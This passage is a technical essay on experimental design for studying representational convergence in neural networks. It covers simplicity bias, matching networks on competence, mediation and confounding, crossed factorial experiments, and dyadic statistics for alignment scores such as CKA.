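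Suppose every network in the linear example receives $(x_1, 10x_2)$ and learns to output $x$. One group follows the gradient term and the other uses weight decay. CKA is 1 within each group but 0.77 between them, although all the networks have the same data and outputs. With isotropic inputs, both biases would lead to the same geometry and every score would be 1. The data should therefore make the two biases favour different solutions, because otherwise we can conclude very little from high alignment between the groups.

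Varying the strength of both biases makes the comparison more informative:

| As both biases get stronger | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both lead to one simple solution | Alignment rises | Alignment rises |
| Each leads to its own solution | Alignment rises | Alignment stays low or falls |
| Neither affects the representation | No change | No change |

With ten networks in each group, there are 45 pairs within each group and 100 across the two groups. The baseline is again the similarity of these pairs before training.

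Morcos and colleagues found clusters among networks trained with different step sizes, which supports the view that each inductive bias leads to its own solution, at least for those networks and that range of step sizes. However, some of the networks might have moved closer to those in other clusters with longer training.

*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) made a more extreme comparison. It used evolutionary search to find representations for the image dataset CIFAR-100 and compared them with those of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The cosine distance between the two stayed close to 1 at all three layers tested. This is not strong evidence that the searches led to different solutions, because cosine distance compares activations unit by unit and can be large when the units have merely been rotated or reordered. Two networks trained from different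 seeds could be just as far apart. CKA or the neighbour score would be a fairer test, with pairs of networks from the same method as a baseline.

### Simple solutions and the structure of the world

A simplicity bias may make networks converge on the same shortcut instead of an accurate model of the world. Huh and colleagues reply that the representation of reality may itself be simple, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. In a thesis, Huh calls this belief an often unspoken axiom of science and accepts that there are counterexamples.

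The reply is weaker than it sounds, because networks learn from photographs and text. Even if the laws of physics are short, they don't provide a short way to tell a dog from a cat in a photograph. The skull example also shows that a bias can miss a simple pattern in the data, since the trained network represented the two sides separately until the last layer. Kumar and colleagues add that the most compressed description of a skull might have no separate part for the jaw, although knowing that a jaw can move is useful for drawing other skulls. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a special purpose may rely on shortcuts or on representations detached from reality.

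If experimenters know the hidden variables behind the data, they can test whether networks that agree with each other also represent those variables accurately. The training set would contain a simple rule that usually gives the right answer and a more complicated rule that always does. The experimenters would strengthen the inductive bias and measure how closely the networks align and how well each one represents the hidden variables. If alignment rose while the hidden variables became harder to recover, the bias would be making the networks converge on the simple rule.

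## Comparing networks of equal competence

Many of the experiments on width, tasks and regularization also changed how well the networks performed. Comparing only networks that perform equally well can remove a bias or create one, depending on how competence is related to the supposed cause and to alignment.

### Three roles for competence

Competence may mediate a cause's effect on convergence. For example, a larger network may learn its task better, which may bring its representation closer to those of other networks.

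Among released models, competence may instead partly indicate a confounder, such as a large budget. A large budget pays for a larger network and also for better data and tuning, which might raise alignment.

It is also possible that several causes raise competence but only one of them affects alignment. Competence is then a common effect. The arrows below run from cause to effect:

| Role of competence | Diagram | What matching on competence does |
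|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Size → competence → alignment | Hides the effect of size |
| Sign of a confounder | Size ← budget → alignment, and budget → competence | Removes part of the bias |
| Common effect | Size → competence ← data quality → alignment | Creates a false link between size and alignment |

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, sort regression variables this way. Adjusting for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome removes bias. Adjusting for a mediator blocks the effect being estimated, and adjusting for a common effect opens a closed path.

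If the experimenter assigns sizes at random, nothing else can influence size, so the middle row no longer applies and the total effect of size needs no correction for competence. Matching networks on competence is useful only for the narrower question of whether size does anything apart from making the network better at its task.

### Two worked examples

Suppose we measure each network's alignment with one fixed reference network, and that

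$$\text{competence} = \text{size} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \text{competence}$$

Adding one unit of size raises alignment by one unit on average. A network of size 1 that had good luck in training (noise of 1) has a competence of 2, as does a network of size 2 that had no such luck (noise of 0), so both have an alignment of 2. Among networks of equal competence, size makes no difference to alignment. The correct conclusion is that size affects alignment only through competence, not that it has no effect.

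In the other example, size has no effect on alignment:

$$\text{competence} = \text{size} + \text{data quality}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \text{data quality}$$

If size and data quality are independent, a plot of alignment against size is flat. But consider only the networks with a competence of 4:

| Size | Data quality | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
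| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Each extra unit of size now goes with one unit less alignment, a slope of −1, because a small network can match a large one only if it had better data. Random noise in competence weakens this false effect but doesn't remove it. If the noise has the same variance as data quality and all the variables are normally distributed, the slope is −0.5.

The two problems can also occur together. If alignment equals competence plus data quality, the total effect of size on alignment is 1 and its direct effect is 0, but the slope among equally competent networks is again −1.

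Comparisons of released models are particularly prone to this error. A small model that performs as well as a much larger one usually has some other advantage, such as cleaner data or longer training. If that advantage also raises alignment, a comparison matched on performance will underestimate the effect of size.

### Equal accuracy after different training histories

If competence alone produced alignment, two equally accurate networks would have nearly the same representation. Mutlu (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, using pairs of small image classifiers trained on MNIST. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, so their CKA was exactly 1 before training. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then on 5 to 9 for another ten. The other trained on them in the reverse order. Both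 then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same batches, for up to 10,000 updates.

Under a rule set in advance, a pair matched if both networks classified at least 97% of test images correctly and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Mutlu checked each pair at a few fixed points in the shared phase and used the earliest one that satisfied the rule. Of the 20 pairs, each with its own seed, 16 matched. Their CKA at the matching point, averaged over the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it, was 0.861.

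Mutlu then tested whether longer training would remove the difference, and ran further controls with five seeds each:

| Comparison | Pairs | Average gap in accuracy (points) | Average CKA | Images on which the pair disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split digits, at the first match | 16 | At most 0.2 | 0.861 | 3.1% |
| Split digits, 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.25 | 0.847 | 2.7% |
| Split digits, 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.18 | 0.810 | 2.9% |
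| Upright and rotated digits, at the first match | 5 | At most 0.2 | 0.838 | 3.2% |
| Smaller step size, 50,000 shared updates, ReLU | 5 | 0.58 | 0.845 | 2.6% |
| The same with LeakyReLU | 5 | 0.13 | 0.885 | 1.4% |

In the fourth row, both networks learned all ten digits throughout, but one started with upright digits and the other with digits rotated by 90 degrees. So the difference doesn't depend on learning separate sets of labels.

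The last two rows test a possible mechanism. A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so a unit switched off by an early task may never recover. LeakyReLU lets a small gradient through, and CKA was higher with it in all five pairs. Mutlu treats this as suggestive because there were only five seeds. The comparison also didn't match the networks for competence. Accuracy differed by an average of 0.58 points within the ReLU pairs but only 0.13 within the LeakyReLU pairs, so the LeakyReLU networks had also become more alike in behaviour.

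These results show that equal accuracy isn't sufficient for full alignment, even when two networks share their architecture, starting weights and final training data. Competence may still contribute to alignment, because every pair was highly competent and a CKA of 0.86 is still high. Chance inflation explains little of that score. With 2,000 test images, unrelated noise would have a CKA of about 0.03 in the convolutional layer, where Mutlu averaged each of the 64 channels over the image, and 0.06 in the fully connected layer. Park's single-task networks were accurate and much less alike, but they had learned different tasks.

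The experiment gives weaker support to Mutlu's other claim, that the difference is a lasting trace of training history. It lacks a control pair with the same history but different batches or starting weights. If such pairs also had a CKA of about 0.86, the order of the tasks would matter no more than the choice of batches or starting weights.

Networks with matched accuracy also behaved differently. After 10,000 updates, the networks in a pair misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images. They disagreed on 2.7%, close to the maximum of 2.9% that they would reach if they never misclassified the same image. If the error and disagreement rates refer to the same test images, the two networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

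Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen fully connected layer. The classifiers' accuracy differed between the two training histories by at most half a percentage point with 500 examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. The two networks thus kept much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently, as Braun and colleagues' linear theory allows.

A small digit classifier can't show how large this effect would be in a modern language or vision model. Classifying digits is an easy task, and by the contravariance principle easy tasks allow many solutions. Mutlu also varied neither width nor the number of tasks. The persistence through 50,000 updates is less surprising than it sounds, because 50,000 updates is 128 passes through the same images, and by then the networks had probably fitted nearly all of them. Their gradients would then be close to zero, and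 without weight decay, very little remained to make the two representations more similar.

### Competence, alignment and local dimension

Competence isn't sufficient for alignment, but the two tend to rise together. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, measured both in released vision models, mainly from the ConvNeXt family of image classifiers. They reduced each representation to its 300 main directions, used regression to predict one model's representation from another's, and took the share of variance explained on new images as the alignment score. When they grouped the models by ImageNet accuracy, models in the more accurate groups were more aligned with each other. The more accurate models also predicted activity in the human visual cortex better.

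Yu and colleagues relate all three trends to local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies around a typical input. They estimated it from the distances $T_1, \dots, T_K$ between an input and its $K$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \ln\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so an input's neighbours are all at similar distances. With $K=3$ neighbours, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1, while distances of 8, 9 and 10 give about 6. In practice, estimates use many more neighbours and average over many inputs.

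Models with lower local dimension were more accurate, aligned more closely with the most accurate model and predicted brain activity better. These correlations weakened as neighbourhood size increased. They were also weaker, but still significant, in a set of 51 models from four architectural families. Larger models and those trained on larger datasets had lower local dimension.

According to Yu and colleagues, local dimension can explain why accuracy and alignment go together. The correlations fit this explanation and others equally well. Greater model size could lower local dimension, which then raises both accuracy and alignment. Or it could raise accuracy, which then lowers local dimension and raises alignment. Yu and colleagues suggest that accurate models lie in the same flat region of the loss and that this makes them both accurate and similar, in which case accuracy would not itself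 cause the similarity.

The choice of reference is another concern. The reference was the most accurate model, a large ConvNeXt trained on captioned web images and then on two versions of ImageNet. Models with similar training will probably resemble it more and also do better on ImageNet, even if accuracy itself has no effect on alignment. Models from the same family also aligned much more closely than models from different families, so architecture clearly mattered. The study is therefore good evidence that competence and alignment are correlated, but it can't show which of the three diagrams is right.

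### Stopping at equal loss

Experimenters who train their own networks can make them equally competent by stopping every run at the same loss, instead of selecting networks that already match. This tests whether task breadth, model size or inductive bias affects alignment when performance is equal.

Setting competence avoids the false slope in the second worked example. Let training time also raise competence, and let the experimenter stop each network at competence $c$:

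$$\text{training time} = c - \text{size} - \text{data quality}$$

Every network stays in the sample, so size and data quality remain independent. Alignment equals data quality, so its slope against size is correctly 0. But if each unit of training time also raises alignment by $k$, the slope becomes $-k$, because larger networks stop training sooner.

Networks of different widths can need very different amounts of training to reach the same loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of width $N$ has a loss of $100/N + 1000/t$ after $t$ updates. To reach a loss of 0.6, a network of width 200 needs 10,000 updates, while a network of width 1,000 needs only 2,000. The wide network is closer to its starting point, and wide untrained networks already resemble one another. Stopping at equal loss could therefore make width seem to raise alignment when it has only shortened training.

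Huang and colleagues matched competence in the recurrent networks whose dynamics became more alike with an extra output. They trained 50 networks per condition and stopped each one three epochs after its squared error reached a threshold of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the task. They also varied width while keeping the strength of feature learning fixed, and found that wider networks had more similar dynamics on all four tasks. Penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights had the same effect. As with extra outputs, these changes did not consistently increase representational similarity, measured by canonical correlation. The results suggest that width and regularization can make dynamics converge at equal competence, but they don't show the same for representations.

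The losses were close but perhaps not equal. At every width, the standard deviation across seeds was about 3% to 18% of the mean loss. This measures only the spread within each width, so the mean loss could still have differed between widths. Three epochs are 384 updates, during which the loss of a network that learns quickly can fall further below the threshold than that of a slower one.

Equal loss is harder to interpret when networks learn different numbers of tasks. An error of 0.01 on one comparison isn't obviously the same level of competence as an average error of 0.01 on three. For experiments on breadth, it would be better to train all the networks on one shared task, vary the extra tasks, and stop each network when it reaches the same performance on the shared task.

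Representations can also keep changing after the loss has stopped falling. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models to fill in missing words in artificial text. They had generated the text themselves, so they knew the lowest possible loss and could train models until the loss was nearly that low. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones adapted better to new tasks than smaller ones, and the same model adapted better after further training even though its loss stayed flat. These differences remained when the researchers froze the representation and trained only a linear classifier on it.

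Liu and colleagues didn't measure alignment between models, but their result shows that networks with the same loss can have different representations. An experimenter should therefore save each network at many points in training and compare networks of different widths both at equal loss and after an equal number of updates. If width raises alignment in both comparisons, neither lower loss nor shorter training alone is likely to explain the increase.

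### Matching individual predictions

Networks with equal accuracy can make very different mistakes, as Mutlu's pairs show. A stricter design matches the networks' answers to each input, either by selecting pairs that agree or by training all the networks to copy one teacher's output probabilities. This design tests whether networks that compute nearly the same function can still have different representations.

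Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that whether equally competent networks have similar representations depends on how closely their predictions match. They consider networks that compute each label's score by multiplying the final representation by a vector for that label, as most classifiers and language models do. If two such networks have the same number of final units and assign exactly the same probability to every label, their final representations match up to an invertible linear map, provided that the representations and label vectors vary in enough directions.

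Two networks can assign nearly equal probabilities to labels and still have very different representations. Suppose one network arranges its labels around a circle with "truck" between "automobile" and "ship", while another puts "truck" between "automobile" and "horse". If both are very confident, they will both assign "truck" a probability close to 1 when shown a picture of a truck, and the probabilities of the neighbouring labels will be too small to affect the comparison much. In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001.

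They found the same kind of rearrangement in two real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. Despite their similar losses, the two networks made different predictions, with a divergence of about 1.1. Each network had only two units in its final layer, which forces ten categories into a plane and makes such rearrangements more likely.

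To match predictions properly, one has to compare the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of unlikely labels. But a network computes its predictions from its representation, so matching them closely nearly matches the outcome itself, at least in the last layer, where the theorem allows representations to differ only by a linear map. Cinelli and colleagues list an effect of the outcome among the bad controls. They note that one can still adjust for it when testing whether the treatment has any effect at all, but this exception doesn't help here, because size also changes predictions through the layers after the representation. The design works best when matching comes from training on a common teacher, because this discards no pairs, and when the comparison concerns earlier layers or the geometry that a linear map can change.

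Training networks to copy a teacher can introduce another imbalance between them. A small network may need much longer than a large one, or may copy the teacher well only on common inputs. The teacher's probabilities also contain far more information than ordinary labels, so the networks are learning a harder task than the original one.

### Tasks that every network can master

If every network performs perfectly, competence can't explain a difference in alignment. An experimenter could therefore choose tasks that even the smallest network can master. This is a good way to study inductive bias, because all the networks have enough capacity, which leaves only the question of which good solution each one learns.

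Comparing only networks of equal competence is a poor way to test the capacity hypothesis, because it excludes networks too small to represent what their tasks require. If alignment still rises with width among the remaining networks, the cause is more likely to be an inductive bias that changes with width, or the averaging over more units that makes wide networks alike, than capacity.

The task should be as detailed as possible within this limit. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any coarser label that follows from it. For example, two networks with the same information about an animal's species also have the same information about whether it is a bird. The reverse doesn't hold, because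 two networks can both recognize birds while one discards feather colour and the other discards beak shape. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input.

This result concerns information and doesn't settle whether the geometry is similar. Easy tasks also don't always lead to varied solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes tasks where simplicity bias makes different recurrent networks converge on effectively the same minimal solution. High alignment on an easy task may therefore be due more to the bias than to the task.

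Networks matched on accuracy can still differ in how long they train after mastering the task. With a fixed number of updates, a wide network may master the task early and spend most of its training on a task it has already solved, while a narrow one masters it just before the end. Networks with perfect accuracy can also differ in confidence. Selecting networks by accuracy creates a further problem. Nielsen and colleagues studied width on a simple artificial task and kept only networks with over 90% accuracy. For the version with six labels, this removed 4 of 20 networks at width 16 but none at width 256. Among the networks they kept, the wider ones were more alike, but the narrow group now contained only its more successful members. If the discarded networks were also the most unusual, the filter made the effect of width look smaller than it was.

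### Separating total and direct effects

The last design estimates how much of an effect passes through competence, instead of trying to remove competence from the comparison. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that suit this purpose. In an experiment on width:

- The *total effect* is the change in alignment when networks become wider and competence changes as it normally would.
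- The *controlled direct effect* is the change when competence stays at a level the experimenter chooses.
- The *natural direct effect* is the change when competence stays at the level that the narrow networks reached by themselves.

The controlled effect can differ between levels of competence. For example, width might matter a great deal among poorly trained networks and hardly at all among good ones. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that the controlled effect also can't be used to calculate the part of the total effect that passes through competence. Natural direct and indirect effects, by contrast, add up to the total effect.

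Natural effects are difficult to measure in medicine, because nobody can give the same patient a treatment and also withhold it. Networks are easier to study. An experimenter can train narrow networks fully, record their loss, and then train wide networks while saving them both when they reach that loss and at the end. With invented scores:

| Networks | Loss | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, fully trained | 0.6 | 0.40 |
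| Wide, stopped at the narrow networks' loss | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Wide, fully trained | 0.3 | 0.70 |

The total effect of width is 0.30. Half of it appears when the networks have equal loss, and the other half as the wide networks improve further. This design doesn't require a narrow network to reach a loss of 0.3, which it may be unable to do.

However, the wide networks also train for longer between the second row and the third, so the second half of the effect reflects both better performance and more training. Pearl notes that experiments can estimate a controlled direct effect if they randomize both the treatment and the mediator, but experimenters cannot set a network's loss directly. They have to change it through something else, such as training time, the amount of data or the step size, and each of these may also affect alignment independently of the loss.

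An experimenter can check whether shorter training explains the direct effect by bringing wide networks to the same loss in two ways. Some stop training early, and others train for the full number of updates on a smaller set of images, chosen so that their loss on new images is also 0.6. If both groups have an alignment of about 0.55, the direct effect probably doesn't come from shorter training. If one group has an alignment of 0.55 and the other 0.40, the result depends on how the experimenter equalized the loss, and the direct effect of width remains unknown.

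## Experiments that cross all three causes

Most of the experiments so far change one cause and hold the other two fixed, so strictly speaking their results apply only at those fixed levels. A crossed, or factorial, experiment trains networks at every combination of levels. It can show whether the effect of one cause depends on the level of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

The linear theory gives a striking example. Suppose the inputs contain 16 uncorrelated variables with equal variance. Each network learns its own random tasks, and the answer to each task is a weighted sum of the variables. A small weight decay selects the solution with the smallest weights. A network too narrow for its tasks keeps only the directions that reduce its error most. If two networks have no tasks in common, their expected CKA depends on how many directions each keeps and how evenly it weights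 them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{16\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the variance that a network gives to the $i$th direction it keeps. Random matrix theory then gives roughly these values:

| Tasks per network | Width 4 | Width 16 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

An experimenter who starts with four tasks and four units and changes one factor at a time would see almost no increase in similarity. Adding tasks raises CKA from 0.23 to 0.25, and adding units doesn't raise it. Adding both raises it to 0.94, because the extra tasks require more units than the narrow networks have, while a few tasks alone don't require the extra units.

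The simplicity bias hypothesis needs a crossed design for another reason. Huh and colleagues propose that larger networks have a stronger bias, which is itself a claim about an interaction. Let $A$ be the average alignment in a condition, and compare two widths that are both large enough for the tasks. The quantity to estimate is

$$I = (A_{\text{wide, strong}} - A_{\text{medium, strong}}) - (A_{\text{wide, none}} - A_{\text{medium, none}})$$

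where "strong" and "none" refer to the regularization. If a bias that grows with size causes the width effect, the first bracket should be positive and the second close to zero.

Crossed experiments are efficient because every run provides evidence about every factor. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 people to test seven components of a therapy together. Seven separate trials of that size would need 4,424. With two levels of two factors and $n$ runs per condition, the estimate of a main effect has variance $\sigma^2/n$, while a difference of differences such as $I$ has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that one trial generally can't test both main effects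 and interactions well, so researchers should choose their aim in advance.

Some experimental designs save runs by leaving out combinations of factors. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding system with 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that main effects stayed separate from interactions between two components. This doesn't work with three factors, because running only half of the eight combinations makes each main effect indistinguishable from the interaction of the other two.

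### Eight vision models and the human brain

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) came closest to a crossed experiment at large scale. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, they trained eight DINOv3 vision models from scratch, varying size, length of training and type of image. DINOv3 learns from images without labels, so the researchers could use the same objective on ordinary photographs, microscope images of cells and satellite images.

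They compared each model with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. For their main measure, the encoding score, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations to brain activity and correlated its predictions for new images with the measured activity. They averaged the correlation over small volumes of the brain, called voxels.

| Parameters | Encoding score after training |
|---|---|
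| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The score rose consistently with model size, but a roughly fifty-fold increase added only 0.011. Training raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters much more, from 0.03 to 0.09. The trained model scored lower than the smallest model in the table, perhaps because the two averages cover different voxels.

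Training on any of the three types of image made the models more similar to the brain. The model trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest scores, both in early visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex. Raugel and colleagues suggest this is because brains also learn from such scenes.

They conclude that size, training and image type affect similarity to the brain "independently and interactively". They did cross size with training length, since they measured models of several sizes throughout training. But their list of models shows that they did not cross size with image type:

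| Parameters | Photographs, 1.7 billion | Photographs, 10 million | Cells, 10 million | Satellite, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | Yes | – | – | – |
| 86 million | Yes | – | – | – |
| 300 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.1 billion | Yes | – | – | – |
| 7 billion | Yes | – | – | – |

Only 8 of the 20 combinations exist, so these models can't show whether size matters more for photographs than for cells. The two photograph columns also differ in more than the number of images. The 300-million-parameter model made about 12 passes over the large set, and about 1,000 over the small set with half the batch size. Each condition has only one trained model, so the significance tests can't measure how much the scores would vary between seeds.

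The experiment varied model size and data, but not the number of tasks or the regularization. It also measured how similar the networks were to brains, not to each other. If two networks' predictions each have a correlation of 0.107 with a voxel's activity, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.98 to 1. Noise in the recordings lowers the correlations with brain activity, but even with perfect recordings, two networks could predict different parts of that activity.

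*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the assumption needed to link similarity between networks to similarity with brains. If certain factors push networks towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then the same factors should make networks more similar to brains. But brains may not share it. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) trained over 600 models under controlled conditions and found that similarity to the visual cortex levelled off as models and datasets grew. Networks could keep becoming more similar to each other after that point.

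### A world for the full experiment

An experiment that crosses all three causes needs a synthetic world with enough hidden structure to exceed a narrow network's capacity. Park's map of cities has only two hidden dimensions, and with its seven tasks, two networks can learn at most three tasks each without overlap.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, built a richer world with 32 tasks on permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One task, for example, is to count how often a number is larger than the next one. Pairs of networks that each learned one task had an average CKA of 0.09 when the two tasks had no direct mathematical relation, barely above the 0.06 expected from noise at this width and number of inputs. Pairs that each learned four tasks, again without direct relations between the two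 sets, averaged 0.29. Meng and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it agrees with Park's finding that breadth raises alignment. Part of the rise may come from the length of the permutations, which ranged from 2 to 30 and affects many of the answers.

The value of 0.29 is still far below Park's 0.85, and weight decay may be one reason. The optimizer in both studies multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\gamma$ at every update, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the weight decay. After $t$ updates at a constant step size, a weight that doesn't affect the loss has shrunk to a fraction $e^{-\eta\gamma t}$ of its starting value. Both studies used $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, but Meng and colleagues trained for only 20,000 updates, which would shrink such a weight by at most 6%. Park's 328,000 updates, with a step size falling steadily to zero, would shrink it by about 39%. The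 tasks and length of training also differed, so this explanation is only a guess, but a crossed experiment could test it.

The 16-variable world from the linear example suits the full experiment well. A fixed random network scrambles the 16 variables into the inputs, and each question asks for a random weighted sum of them. The three factors have three levels each, because two levels can't show a plateau:

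| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions per network | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Width, relative to the width needed for all 16 variables | One quarter | Equal | Four times |
| Total weight decay, $\eta\gamma t$ | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

With five seeds per condition, this makes 27 conditions and 135 runs. A few further choices keep the factors separate:

- Every network has 64 outputs. Networks with fewer questions repeat them, the redundant-label control.
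- Every run draws its own questions, starting weights and data order, so no two networks share a task.
- All networks train on fresh inputs for the same number of updates, with step sizes set by maximal update parameterization. Where this lowers $\eta$ for wider networks, $\gamma$ has to rise to keep $\eta\gamma$ the same.
- Answers contain no noise, so gradient noise stops selecting a representation once a network fits its data. The starting weights shouldn't be very small, because Shi and colleagues found that very small weights also made linear networks align.

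Drawing new tasks for every run matters because five seeds on one choice of tasks could easily give a misleading answer. In another experiment, Meng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on four properties each and varied how many properties in one set had a close relative in the other. Average CKA was 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.36 with zero, one, two and four related pairs, respectively. The difference between four related pairs and none averaged 0.07 across 12 combinations of task set and seed, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 70 independent combinations.

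The networks must also train long enough to learn the broadest set of questions. Meng and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed in a companion world of integer tasks, and accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. If the same happened here, networks trained on more questions would also be less competent. Pilot runs, excluded from the final analysis, should determine how long to train, how wide the networks need to be, and the strongest weight decay that barely raises the loss.

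Researchers should run linear networks first, because these take almost no computing and the table at the start of this section gives the values that the weight-decay conditions should approach. If the results are far from these values, the code has a mistake or the networks need more training, and researchers can fix either problem before moving on to nonlinear networks.

### Statistics for pairs of networks

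The 135 networks form 9,045 pairs, but they are still only 135 independent units, the same problem as with pairs of released models. Neuroscientists face it too when they correlate the brain activity of every pair of people watching a film. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, model each pair's score as

$$z_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

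Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the contributions of the two networks, and $e_{ij}$ is the part specific to that pair. Two pairs that share a network then have a correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5. Five networks form ten pairs, and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$ with six of the others.

If each score has variance $v$, the average over all pairs of $n$ networks has variance

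$$v\left[\frac{4\rho}{n} + \frac{2(1-2\rho)}{n(n-1)}\right]$$

For $\rho = 0.25$, the ten pairs in a condition carry as much information as four independent pairs. All 9,045 pairs together carry as much as 134 independent pairs, so treating them as independent would make the standard error about eight times too small.

Each network's contribution can also depend on its width, breadth and regularization, so this model is suitable for estimating interactions. The model assumes a particular form for the data, but Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, offer a check that assumes less. Their method for estimating a regression's standard errors allows any correlation between pairs that share a member. When they reanalyzed a study of military disputes between pairs of countries, some standard errors were several times larger than in an analysis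 that ignored all clustering, and one predictor was no longer significant. In their simulations, the method was reliable with about 50 to 100 units. The full experiment has enough networks, but a single condition with five does not.

A permutation test is simpler for main effects. To test width, the experimenter shuffles the width labels among whole networks and recalculates the average alignment at each width. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference would arise by chance. Meng and colleagues used such a test on networks each trained on one of 16 properties. They averaged over seeds, shuffled the property labels and recalculated the gap in CKA between related and unrelated properties. CKA was 0.14 for related properties and 0.09 for unrelated ones ($p = 0.015$).

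The permutation test must shuffle labels only among networks that share the other two factors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that, across 21 language models, one measure of their representations correlated at 0.84 with how well they transferred between languages. Shuffling across all the models gave $p = 0.0001$, but shuffling only within model families gave $p = 0.405$, which is little evidence of a relationship inside the families. A permutation test is less suited to interactions because shuffling the labels also removes the main effects. The model of network contributions is therefore the better tool for $I$.

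Some runs may fail to train. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models that differed only in seed ended with clearly worse predictions. The study separated these three from the other five by prediction quality before calculating its results. The crossed experiment should do the same within each condition, because narrow networks will have a higher loss than wide ones even when training succeeds. It should also report how many runs failed and whether including them changes the result.

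Five seeds per condition are enough to detect only large effects. If the alignment scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\rho = 0.25$, the experiment could detect a main effect of regularization of about 0.07 with 80% power, but an average interaction $I$ would have to be at least about 0.16. Using 20 seeds in the 12 conditions that enter $I$ would lower the smallest detectable interaction to about 0.07 and bring the total to 315 runs.

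### Decision rules

The main scores should be CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score, both measured at the last hidden layer and calibrated against a null. The experimenter should also report canonical correlation and the accuracy of a linear readout of the 16 variables.

The choice of test inputs also adds uncertainty. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with brain recordings and found that, in a higher visual area, the choice of images added far more uncertainty than the choice of seed. In a synthetic world, researchers can generate several thousand test inputs and repeat the analysis on new ones.

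The rules below should be in writing before the main runs begin. They extend the earlier predictions for single causes to the crossed experiment.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More questions raise alignment at both larger widths, with and without weight decay | Task breadth matters by itself |
| Alignment rises with width until the questions fit, at every level of weight decay, and the rise ends later for networks with more questions | Capacity matters |
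| At equal loss, weight decay raises alignment, and a further rise past the needed width disappears without it | A simplicity bias that grows with size matters |
| More questions raise alignment only in networks with enough width and weight decay | The causes work in combination |
| Conditions with equal loss have equal alignment, however they reached that loss | Competence explains convergence better than any separate effect of the three causes |
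| Main effects and interactions all lie within 0.05 of zero, with narrow error bars, although the networks learned their tasks | None of the three causes matters in this world |

An effect that also appears in untrained networks isn't evidence for any of the causes. The last row needs the larger number of seeds because with five seeds the error bars on $I$ would be about ±0.1, so not detecting an interaction would be only weak evidence that none exists.

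The test that removes the bias needs particular care. In the linear world, the first layer of an untrained network is a random matrix. Two such networks have a CKA of about 0.5 at width 16 and 0.8 at width 64, simply because wider networks average over more random units. If networks trained without weight decay stay close to their starting weights, they will show the same rise:

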